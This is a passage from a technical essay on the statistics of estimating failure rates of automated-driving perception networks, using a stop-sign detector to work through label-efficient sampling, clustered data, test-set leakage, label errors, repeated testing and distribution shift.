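Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels according to its size, so the confident stratum gets 900 and the other gets 100. This lowers the standard error only from 30 to 29. Neyman allocation makes n_h proportional to W_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so strata with more variable results get more labels for their size. The confident stratum then gets 594 labels and the other gets 406, which lowers the standard error to 19.

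Neyman allocation requires the failure rates p_h, which the developer is trying to estimate. The network's confidence scores can supply a guess, but networks are often overconfident. If the scores implied a failure rate of 0.001% in the confident stratum instead of the true 0.2%, that stratum would get only 94 labels and the standard error would rise to 41, worse than with random labelling. The 94 labels would usually include no failures, so the developer would have no sign of the problem.

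Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many recognition tasks using real image collections. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random labelling, but proportional allocation never did. Proportional allocation's gains in precision ranged from none to tenfold, depending on the task, and Fogliato and colleagues recommend it as the default.

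**Active testing**, introduced in *Active Testing* (2021), chooses the images one at a time. At step m, the tester picks image i with probability Q_m(i), giving higher probabilities to images on which a second model, the surrogate, expects larger errors. A plain average of the results would exaggerate the failure rate, so each result gets a weight. With N images in the pool, M labels to spend, and ℓ_m equal to 1 if the network failed on the m-th chosen image and 0 otherwise,

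The average loss over a pool of N samples can be estimated from M of them, drawn one at a time without replacement, as R = (1/M) Σ V_m · ℓ_m, where V_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · Q_m) − 1). Here ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th sample drawn, and Q_m is the probability with which it was chosen from those remaining. The weights V_m correct for choosing some samples with higher probability than others. If every remaining sample is equally likely to be chosen, each weight is 1 and R is the ordinary mean of the M losses.

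If every remaining image is equally likely to be selected, all the weights equal 1 and the formula is the ordinary average. The weights keep the estimate right on average for any choice of Q, as long as every image has some chance of selection. The estimate can still be imprecise, because an image with a tenth of the usual selection probability has a weight of about 9 at the start of sampling, so one unexpected failure on that image counts as about nine failures.

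**Prediction-powered inference** leaves the choice of labels random and uses the unlabelled images in the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from an automatic guess f at the quantity of interest. Here it could come from a larger network, too slow to run in a car, that checks the stop-sign network's answers and flags those it considers wrong. With Y = 1 for a real failure, n labelled images and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

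R = (average of f over the N unlabelled images) − (average of f − Y over the n labelled images).

The first term is the checker's estimate, and the second corrects its bias. The 95% interval is R ± 1.96 · √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N), where σ² is the variance. If the checker is usually right, f − Y is nearly always zero, so its variance is small.

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 images and finds 10 failures. The checker flags 8 of them, plus 5 images that the network got right. It also flags 140 of another 10,000 unlabelled images. The estimated failure rate is 1.4% − (13 − 10)/1,000 = 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. The labels alone give 1.0% with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, so the checker reduces the standard error only slightly.

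*PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can make the intervals wider than those from the labels alone, and multiplies the predictions by a tuning factor λ to prevent this. In the example, the best λ is about one half, which gives an estimate of roughly 1.05% with a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. Matching that standard error with labels alone would take about 1,700 random labels.

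The developer must not use the same labelled images to train the checker and to correct it. In a simulation with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time when the same labels were used for both. Cross-fitting, which makes each prediction with a model trained on other parts of the data, raised this to 94%.

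### How many labels do these methods save?

The reduction in labelling depends mainly on how closely the predictions track the true values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, with plenty of unlabelled data, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², the squared correlation between the predictions and the true values. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of labels needed, and one of 0.3 reduces it by 9%.

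The largest data savings reported for driving come from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It used the same algebra, with a simulator as the checker and real drives as the labels. The study estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections from 138 real drives, each with a simulated copy, and 781 additional simulated drives. This estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. A second experiment, on the driving data set nuPlan, used a simulation that takes little compute to predict the results of one that takes more. For one measure of how far the car strayed from a reference path, it needed 303 to 350 runs of the more compute-intensive simulation instead of 715, a reduction of 51% to 58%.

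A saving this large is unlikely for rare failures. The distance at intersections, an average to which every drive contributes, had a correlation of 0.995 between simulation and reality. How often the time to a collision fell below one second is closer to a measure of failure, and its correlation between the two simulations was only about 0.43, so the saving by the rule of thumb is at most 18%. Luo and colleagues raised the correlation by training a small network to translate one measure into the other. They note that their method covers mean performance, not tail risk, and assumes randomly drawn samples, whereas developers often collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) adds that such methods work under explicit assumptions and do not provide a general confidence score for simulation results.

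For image recognition, the evidence is mixed. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) estimated the average loss of classifiers on two standard image collections with up to 500 labels. Ordinary active testing did worse than random labelling on both collections, probably because the surrogate poorly predicted where the errors were. Combining active testing with prediction-powered inference did better than both methods, except in one setting where it only matched random labelling. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also chooses labels adaptively and updates the predictions as labels arrive. On eight data sets it usually beat an earlier adaptive method, but simpler methods, including uniform random sampling, were sometimes more efficient.

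Some labelling tools save effort in a way that makes their labels unsuitable for estimating error rates. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a tool for evaluating test drives that sends only low-confidence detections to a human and reduces the labelling work by more than 40%. The tool is useful for producing labels, but nobody checks the confident detections, so an estimate based on its labels would leave out every confident error.

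Rare failures are hard for all these methods. The checker in the example finds 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of correct answers. The formulas of Chen and colleagues show that it saves up to 49% of the labels when the failure rate is 1%, but only 19% when the rate is 0.2%, because most of its flags are then false alarms. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar difficulty with language models. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, direct sampling found no failures in most cases. Weighted sampling often gave estimates far below the true rate, or far above it when one rare failure with a large weight dominated.

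A developer with 1,000 labels can still use the checker to find failures, by labelling all 140 flagged images and a random 860 of the 9,860 unflagged ones. If the network fails on none of those 860, the unflagged images may still contain up to 32 failures, at 95% confidence. If the developer had instead labelled 1,000 images chosen at random from all 10,000 and found no failures, the limit for the full set would have been 28.

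## When do 1,000 test samples count as fewer than 1,000?

The calculations so far assumed 1,000 independent, correctly labelled images that had not influenced the network. Driving data rarely meet these assumptions. A test team takes its images from video of a limited number of drives, and Abrecht and colleagues consider even an approximately independent sample of road scenes very difficult to obtain. The team may also have driven down streets that appear in the training data, mislabelled some signs, or used the same images to test many earlier versions of the network.

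### Fifty frames from one drive

Suppose the 1,000 stop-sign images come from 20 drives, with 50 frames from each. Frames from the same drive share the weather, the camera and often the sign itself, so misses tend to cluster within a drive. How strongly they cluster depends on the cause. *The missing link* gives the example of a component that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain causes the errors, one can treat successive ones as independent, but if the car's surface reflects badly, the error keeps recurring.

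The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variance in the results that comes from differences between drives. If ρ is 0, frames from the same drive are as informative as frames from different drives, while at 1 all 50 frames give the same result and the drive counts as one sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, describes the correction for such clusters as a sliding scale between these extremes.

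To derive the correction, give each frame the value 1 if the network fails on it and 0 if not. With a failure rate p, each value has variance p(1 − p), and two frames from the same drive have covariance ρ · p(1 − p). Each of the n frames shares its drive with m − 1 others, so the variance of the total number of failures is

n · p(1 − p) + n(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p) = n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to classifiers. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the 1,000 frames carry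 as much information as about 64 independent images, and the standard error is about four times what it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

| Test set | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drives, 1 frame each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 drives, 5 frames each | 833 | 455 |
| 20 drives, 50 frames each | 290 | 64 |
| 20 drives, 500 frames each | 385 | 66 |

Taking ten times as many frames from the same 20 drives barely increases the effective sample size. However many frames there are, it cannot exceed the number of drives divided by ρ. That limit is 67 in this example, and the team needs more drives to raise it.

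A tester who prefers not to estimate ρ can resample whole drives, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 20 drives at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, keeps all their frames and calculates the failure rate. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Suppose the network missed 10 signs in 1,000 frames, all on one drive. The interval then runs from 0% to 3%, because a resample usually contains that drive zero to three times. Treating the frames as independent would give an interval of 0.48% to 1.83%.

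*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples in this way because its 6,019 test frames, from the public driving data set nuScenes, come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a test of models that predict how a video continues, measured the size of the effect. Its 27,000 trials came from 704 videos, and resampling whole videos made the confidence intervals up to 2.12 times wider. For the worst-affected result, this is a design effect of 4.5, so the 27,000 trials counted as only about 6,000 independent ones. Grouping the videos by actor captured little additional dependence. A driving team could use the same method to check whether drives by the same vehicle or in the same city also resemble each other.

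Twenty drives is a small number even for these methods. Anglin simulated 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a ρ of about 0.1. Resampling only the people gave nominal 95% intervals that covered the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling each person's texts as well raised coverage to 94.7%. The formula also needs a correction, using the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution. With 20 drives, this reduces the effective sample size from 64 to 56.

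### When no frame fails

A perfect score gives no information about ρ, because the results do not vary. Every bootstrap resample has zero failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the textbook interval. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual standard errors for clustered data also give the wrong coverage on small data sets.

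The design effect is only a rough guide here, because even if the tester knew that ρ was 0.3, the upper limit would still depend on how the failures are spread over the drives. If the network works perfectly on most drives but misses about a third of the signs on a few, 20 drives without a miss give a 95% limit of 4.6%, the same limit as 64 independent images without a miss. The limit is 1.9% if the failure rate instead varies more gradually from drive to drive, following a Beta distribution with the same ρ.

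Counting drives instead of frames gives a limit on the miss rate that needs no assumption about ρ. If none of 20 independently chosen drives contains a miss, then at 95% confidence no more than 13.9% of drives contain one. If every drive has the same number of frames, the miss rate per frame can't be higher than that either. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.2% this way takes 1,497 drives without a miss. A tester who has seen no misses has no data to show that the network's misses are scattered, though this standard seems harsh if they really are.

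### Streets the network has already seen

Leakage means information from the test set has reached the training data. The simplest case is putting frames from one drive into both sets, which developers usually avoid by assigning each whole drive to a single set. But two drives on different days may still follow the same street, so some leakage can remain.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap in two data sets for online mapping, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In online mapping, a network draws a map of the surrounding road from the car's current sensor data. In nuScenes, 79% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%. The study then divided the data by location, so that training and test streets no longer overlapped, and retrained the networks. The best camera-based network's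 score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 points out of 100 on nuScenes, and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

With the original division, one network correctly drew a side road that no camera image showed. It had evidently learned to recognise the place and recall its map. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives raised the nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points with the original division but by at most 0.7 with the geographic one, which also suggests that networks were memorising places.

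Mapping is probably close to the worst case, because the correct answer at a given place stays the same. Cars and pedestrians move, so a network that detects them gains less from having trained on the same street. Stop signs do not move, so for them the leak could determine whether a network meets its target. Suppose 80% of the test images show signs from the training data, and the network misses none of these but 1% of the rest. Its measured miss rate is 0.2%, exactly on target, but its miss rate on new streets is five times that.

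The main remedy is to split training and test data by place, and each drive and each vehicle also needs to stay on one side of the split. This is not always the right choice. Anglin points out that a classifier that will only ever process texts by known people may legitimately exploit those people's habits. Similarly, a robotaxi that never leaves one mapped district may benefit from training on that district's signs. But a car sold for use throughout Germany will mostly encounter signs that were not in its training data.

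### When the labels are less reliable than the network

A tester counts a failure when the network's output disagrees with the label, but the label can be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

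Driving data sets have similar problems. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a German street data set, and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed. Their *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) extended the work to more object classes and data sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The relabelling produced 60% more labelled objects in KITTI and 5% more in Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. Much of the increase in KITTI comes from small objects and areas that the original labellers had deliberately left out. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new labellers largely agreed, the missing labels equal 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Across four data sets, roughly 1% to 4% of the objects checked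 had the wrong class, such as a van labelled as a car.

Changing the labels changed the scores substantially. The score of one detector, YOLOv8-L, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 points on KITTI but rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes. The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same, so imperfect labels may be good enough for choosing between networks, but they are not good enough for testing a network against an absolute limit such as 0.2%.

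In the stop-sign test, labels can be wrong in two ways, with opposite effects. If 1% of the images labelled "stop sign" contain no stop sign, a perfect network appears to miss about 10 signs in 1,000. This is easy to put right, because someone can look at the 10 images again. Signs that the labellers overlooked are worse, since they never enter the test set, and nobody will recheck an image on which the labeller and the network agree. Such signs are likely to be small, hidden or faded, which also makes them hard for the network. Let u be the share of real signs without a label, v the network's miss rate on those signs, and p its miss rate on the labelled ones. The true miss rate is

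(1 − u) · p + u · v.

If the network misses 0.1% of the labelled signs and 10% of the unlabelled ones, and 3% of signs have no label, its true miss rate is 0.4%. The test counts only labelled signs, so it gives a rate of 0.1%, half the permitted 0.2%, when the true rate is twice the limit. A safety argument can deduct an allowance for label errors from the 0.2%, but only with evidence that the allowance is well below 0.2%. To show at 95% confidence that at most 0.05% of labels are wrong, an auditor would have to recheck 5,990 labels without finding an error, four times the number of images the failure-free test itself requires. Audits of driving data are much less precise than that. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of the class labels in KITTI are wrong, plus or minus 2.3 percentage points.

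Relabelling helps but falls far short of the target. Even after an elaborate procedure, experts found that 3.8% of objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI still had no label. Software that looks for label errors also misses many. The best method in the 2026 comparison found 62% of KITTI's errors, and 43% of its alarms were false. In *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022), a search for planted errors did worst on traffic lights and traffic signs.

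Having another network label the test data is cheaper, but the network being tested is then scored against that network's errors. *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, includes object labels produced by a detector. A human reviewer checked a sample of frames and found that the detector had marked only 31% of the traffic lights. The sample contained only five stop signs, and the detector had marked four of them.

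### Choosing among versions on one test set

Developers usually test a network, change something and test it again, often on the same images. Suppose a developer produces 50 versions, each with a true miss rate of 0.2%, and tests them all on the same 1,497 images of signs. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score would be 92%. If all versions missed the same signs, it would still be 5%. For real versions, the chance lies somewhere in between.

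The bias can grow when each new version depends on earlier results. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) generated data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They then selected the variables that happened to match the labels in both the training data and the test data, and the resulting classifier scored about 63% on the test data. To limit this bias, they proposed keeping the test set behind software that returns the training score when the test score is close to it, and otherwise returns the test score with random noise added.

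In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking used another part that they had never been scored on. The two scores mostly agreed, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

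This is good news for ordinary benchmarks, but a safety test differs from a Kaggle competition in two ways. Competitors saw only overall scores, whereas a company's engineers can look at each missed sign and collect training images that resemble it. Many competitions also score entries on thousands of samples, so one lucky sample changes little, but the result of the stop-sign test depends on whether the network misses zero signs or one.

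A Bonferroni correction for 50 versions raises the required number of failure-free images from 1,497 to 3,451. The correction holds even if the developer builds each version after hearing that the last one failed, as long as the tester reveals nothing else and retires the test set once a version passes. The test results can then lead to only 50 different networks. If the developer also learns which signs the network missed, the results could lead to many more than 50 possible networks, and the correction no longer covers them all.

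Using fresh images for every version doesn't remove the need for the correction. If each of these networks has a 5% chance of passing its own test, at least one of 50 will still pass 92% of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore require both separate test sets and the correction when they test two redundant networks, which takes 2.46 times as much data as testing one at 95% confidence.

### What an old result is worth after retraining

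Retraining replaces F in the formula R(P) = Σ P(x) · F(x), so the old bound does not apply to the retrained network, even if the developer changes only the random numbers that set the initial parameters. *EviScope* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting distant objects, estimated the method's advantage over a simpler one on 75 driving scenes. Resampling only the scenes gave a 95% interval from +0.23 to +1.72 points. Also resampling the three training runs gave an interval from −0.08 to +2.38, which includes zero, so the method may have no advantage.

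Developers routinely retrain driving networks. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuous loop in which developers collect wrong predictions from cars in use, correct the labels, retrain the network and redeploy it. One pass through this loop can make a test report out of date. If the collected images come from the test streets, retraining on them also causes leakage.

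The old network's test result is still useful. The new network can fail on an image that the old one got right only if their outputs differ. Its failure rate is therefore at most the old failure rate plus the rate of differences, and finding differences requires no labels. Suppose the old network passed a test that put its miss rate below 0.07%. The developer runs both networks on 20,000 new images taken at known stop signs, and their outputs differ on 40. People label those 40 and find that the new network is wrong on 15. The upper limit on the rate of new misses is 0.12%, so the new network's total miss rate is below 0.2%. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, their sum holds with 95% confidence. The developer needs to label only 40 images instead of a full test set, provided that the 20,000 images are independent and neither network trained on them.

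This works only if the update changes few outputs. In the ImageNet comparison by Ricci and colleagues, new errors appeared on 6.1% of the images, which would make the bound useless. Recognizing stop signs is an easier task, so the differences would presumably be rarer, but they have to be very rare to meet a target of 0.2%. If they are not, the developer has to test the new network from the beginning.

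## Does a test result still hold when driving conditions differ from the test data?

A network can do worse on the road than in the test even if nobody retrains it, because the failure rate R(P) depends on the population P as well as on the network. The measured failure rate reflects differences between the training data and the test data, but not differences between the test data and the road. For example, if a developer trains the stop-sign network on daytime images and tests it partly on night images, the network will probably miss more signs at night, and the measured failure rate includes those misses. But if the test set contains no snow, the network gets the same score whether it recognises every snow-covered sign or none of them. No analysis of the test results can distinguish these two cases, so the developer needs information about the road itself.

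### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct answer, and let P describe the test data and Q the road. A population gives a probability to every pair of x and y, which can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for image x, and P(x | y) is the probability of image x among all images whose correct answer is y.

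| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | The car drives more at night |
| Label-frequency shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | The car moves to a town with fewer stop signs |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x), in the pure case | A round sign with "50" means km/h in Germany and mph in Britain |

Covariate shift changes the failure rate by making difficult images more or less common. Label-frequency shift would not change the measured miss rate for stop signs, because that test uses only images with a sign, but it does change how likely a detection is to be correct. Suppose the network finds 99.8% of signs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other images. If 10% of all images contain a stop sign, about 0.9% of its detections are wrong, but if only 1% do, about 9% are wrong.

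Under concept shift, the frozen network gives the same output for an input x as before, but that output is now wrong, so F(x) changes.

Any of these shifts can occur inside the ODD. If the ODD is all public roads in Germany, more night driving is a shift inside it, and the safety claim still has to hold. If the car drives on to Britain, it leaves the ODD, and the system should detect this. The standard ISO 34503 has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle may actually meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) notes that this domain is often broader than the ODD, and assesses test data only against the overlap between the two.

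Staying inside the operational design domain (ODD) does not guarantee that a test result still holds, because the ODD description is much less detailed than the images. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an ageing camera changes the images a network receives. This can happen even when the roads, weather, traffic and ODD description stay the same.

### The same network with more night driving

As before, the share of night images can decide whether an unchanged network meets its target. Suppose this time that the stop-sign network misses 0.1% of signs by day and 2% at night. If 5% of the test images are night images, its miss rate is

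0.95 · 0.1% + 0.05 · 2% = 0.195%,

just inside the 0.2% target. The car then goes to customers who commute in winter, and 30% of the signs it passes come up at night. The miss rate is now

0.70 · 0.1% + 0.30 · 2% = 0.67%,

more than three times the limit.

A larger test set with the same 5% of night images does not help:

| Test images | Misses, if the test goes as expected | 95% interval for the miss rate |
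|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 100,000 | 195 | 0.17% to 0.22% |
| 10,000,000 | 19,500 | 0.192% to 0.198% |

The interval from 1,000 images contains the car's error rate on the road, 0.67%, only because it is so wide. With 100,000 images, the tester would confidently rule out that true rate. With ten million, the network passes, but the error rate the tester has measured to three digits is still wrong for the road. Separate error rates for day and night would be more useful, if someone knows how much of the car's driving is at night.

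### How much worse can it get?

There is a limit on the damage that a shift can do, and it depends on how far apart the two populations are. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, summed over all inputs x.

It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no input in common. A distance of 0.05 means that no collection of situations differs in probability by more than 5 percentage points between the two. If the correct answers stay the same, then

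|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof takes four steps:

1. By the definition of the failure rate, R(Q) − R(P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · F(x).
2. F(x) is either 0 or 1, so this sum is largest if the network fails on every input that is more common on the road and on no others. The difference is therefore at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the inputs for which Q(x) is larger.
3. P and Q each add up to 1, so whatever some inputs gain in probability, others lose. The total gain is half of Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, which is TV(P, Q).
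4. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for R(P) − R(Q).

For concept shift, the same argument works if one replaces x by the pair (x, y) throughout.

A network that makes no errors on 1,000 test images has a failure rate below 0.3% under test conditions, at 95% confidence. If driving conditions are at a distance of 0.05 from the test data, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 5.3% on the road. The shift accounts for 5 percentage points of that, so a larger test cannot lower the bound below 5%. If a test showed a failure rate of 0.1%, the distance could be no more than 0.001 for the bound to guarantee 0.2% on the road.

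The bound is usually far too pessimistic. In the day-night example, 25% of the probability moves from day to night, so the distance is 0.25 (if the day images and the night images are otherwise unchanged). The bound would allow a miss rate of about 25%, whereas the true rate is 0.67%. The following identity explains the discrepancy:

R(Q) − R(P) = TV(P, Q) · (a − b),

where a is the average failure rate on the inputs that became more common, weighted by how much each gained, and b is the same average for those that became rarer. Here a is 2% and b is 0.1%, so the miss rate rises by 0.25 · 1.9%, or 0.475 percentage points. The bound assumes the worst case, with a at 100% and b at zero.

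The bound is much more useful if the developer knows something about a. If the developer can show that the network fails on at most 10% of the inputs that are more common on the road than in the test data, the limit in the earlier example drops from 5.3% to 0.8%. But the developer has no evidence about a for inputs that nobody thought to collect, so the network might fail on nearly all of them.

### Measuring the distance to the road

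The distance is also hard to measure. Two sets of camera images almost never share an identical image, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 even for two drives down the same street. Engineers therefore sort the data into categories such as "rain, city, night" and compare how often each occurs. This can hide differences within a category. If the test's night images show lit streets and the car drives on unlit ones, the share of night images may match while the network faces a much harder task. The distance between categories is only a lower limit on the real distance, so using it in the bound proves nothing unless the images within each category are alike. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list all the properties of the world that matter.

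Finer categories miss fewer differences between driving conditions but need more data. Five factors with two levels each give 32 categories. If all 32 are equally common, a random sample of 1,000 road situations will differ from its population by a distance of about 0.07 on average, just by chance. That is more than the 0.05 in the example. Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 categories, and a sample of 1,000 would leave most of them empty.

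Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe three attempts to measure representativeness. Langner and colleagues compared recorded test drives with reference statistics for the ODD, de Gelder and colleagues compared generated scenarios with real driving, and Hiller and colleagues drew reference figures from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. All three treat the reference data as the truth, whereas Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the real frequencies as uncertain. They start from an assumption about how often each category occurs, give it the weight of 5 to 20 observations, update it with observed counts, and report a range of distances instead of one number.

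In their worked example, a suite of 1,600 artificial scenarios deliberately contains extra bad weather, night and heavy traffic, yet it comes out at a distance of only 0.001 to 0.005 from the road. This result looks like an artefact. If one estimates the road's frequencies from the suite's own counts, the distance is

w / (w + 1,600) · (distance between the initial assumption and the suite),

where w is the weight of the initial assumption. That is close to zero whatever the suite contains. The published distances for weights of 5, 10 and 20 fit this formula almost exactly, with an initial distance of about 0.37. The paper itself warns that suites and road statistics often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can conceal shared biases. Its category-by-category comparison may be more useful than the total, since it can show a developer which situations are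 missing.

Another approach is to compare the images directly. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, brightened or darkened every pixel in images from a simple driving simulator and measured how much the altered images' colour histograms overlapped with those of unaltered frames. The steering network could still steer at a brightness shift of +40 on the scale of 0 to 255, was at its limit at +80, and could no longer steer at +120. They propose an overlap threshold below which the system should hand over control. But the same shift of +40 left one pair of frames with an overlap of 63% and another with 37%, so the threshold would depend on the scene. A histogram also doesn't record where things are in the image, and a branch in front of a stop sign barely changes it.

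### A remade test set

Since the bound is loose and the distance uncertain, measured results from real networks are the best guide to the size of the problem. In a classic experiment, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known image collections, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. To avoid introducing a shift, they used the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

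Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was chance, but the drop was too large for that, since 10,000 images give an interval of at most about ±1 point. The second was that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test images. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new images. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

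*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the ImageNet accuracy loss to a subtle error in matching the images' difficulty. The replication had used the share of human labellers who accepted an image as an example of its class. With few labellers per image, some images got a high share by luck and were harder than they appeared. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. This makes the networks look better, but it is not reassuring for testers, because careful researchers trying to copy a test set produced a harder one without noticing.

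### Losses in driving

Studies of driving usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The losses in mAP below show how sensitive networks are to each kind of change, but one can't convert them into a number of missed signs because mAP is not a failure rate.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on about 12,000 clear daytime images from the BDD100K data set and tested them on ACDC, a data set of difficult conditions.

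| Condition | Loss relative to the clear-weather score | Buses and trucks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0% to 3% | 424 |
| Snow | 16% to 24% | 241 |
| Rain | 19% to 35% | 753 |
| Night | 50% to 63% | 79 |

The score is an average over cars, buses, trucks and people, each with equal weight, so half of the night result comes from 79 vehicles. The loss was smaller for cars alone. At night, one detector, YOLOv8m, lost 22% of its score for cars, 77% for buses and 87% for trucks. It still missed 45% of cars, up from 24%. The data set changed along with the weather, so darkness and rain may not explain the whole loss. Scores barely fell in fog, which suggests that the change of data set did little harm by itself, though the foggy scenes may have been easier in other ways.

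A simulator can change one thing at a time. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mercedes-Benz, compares camera positions for an SUV and a small car in the same simulated scenes. The small car's cameras were 50 cm lower and closer together. Detectors trained on one set of cameras and tested on the other lost 19.6 mAP points on average. The loss depended heavily on the detector's design. BEVFormer, which collects image features on a fixed grid around the car, lost 7.2 points, while StreamPETR, which keeps a list of objects and updates their positions, lost 37.3. Retraining on images that software had re-rendered from the small car's viewpoint cut the average loss on that car from 18.5 points to 7.8. A manufacturer that uses the same network in two car models therefore can't assume that a test result from one applies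 to the other, even on the same roads.

Accuracy also drops when a network is used in another city, but it is less clear by how much. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used nuScenes, a data set from Boston and Singapore. On Boston scenes, a detector trained only in Singapore scored 10.2 mAP points, compared with 16.5 for one trained in both cities. A network that maps the road layout as seen from above scored 43 points instead of 76. These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the city, because the networks trained in both cities had more than twice as much training data, which may have included the test scenes.

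The result is similar in the opposite direction. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a driving model trained only in Boston. Its planned paths led to a collision in 0.01% of cases there and in 0.10% to 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, which is 10 to 51 times as often. This ratio is very rough because nuScenes has only about 6,000 test frames in all, so the Boston figure rests on hardly any collisions.

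*SignRAG* (2025) tested a system that compares a photographed traffic sign with a library of official designs. The system recognised 82% of 181 signs filmed from a vehicle, about 13 percentage points less than with ideal images. With so few signs, the 82% is uncertain by five or six points either way.

Driving conditions also shift over time, as the example of electric scooters showed. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes how to look for the effects by training a network on all data up to a certain date, then testing it separately on each later period. A network can score well on an ordinary test set, drawn from the same years as its training data, and still fail on later data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) applied a similar method to a collection of satellite images and found that one network's performance stayed acceptable for about five years on average. That figure doesn't carry over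 to cars, because roads may change faster or slower than land use, but a developer could run the same analysis on dated fleet images.

### Do larger and pretrained networks lose less?

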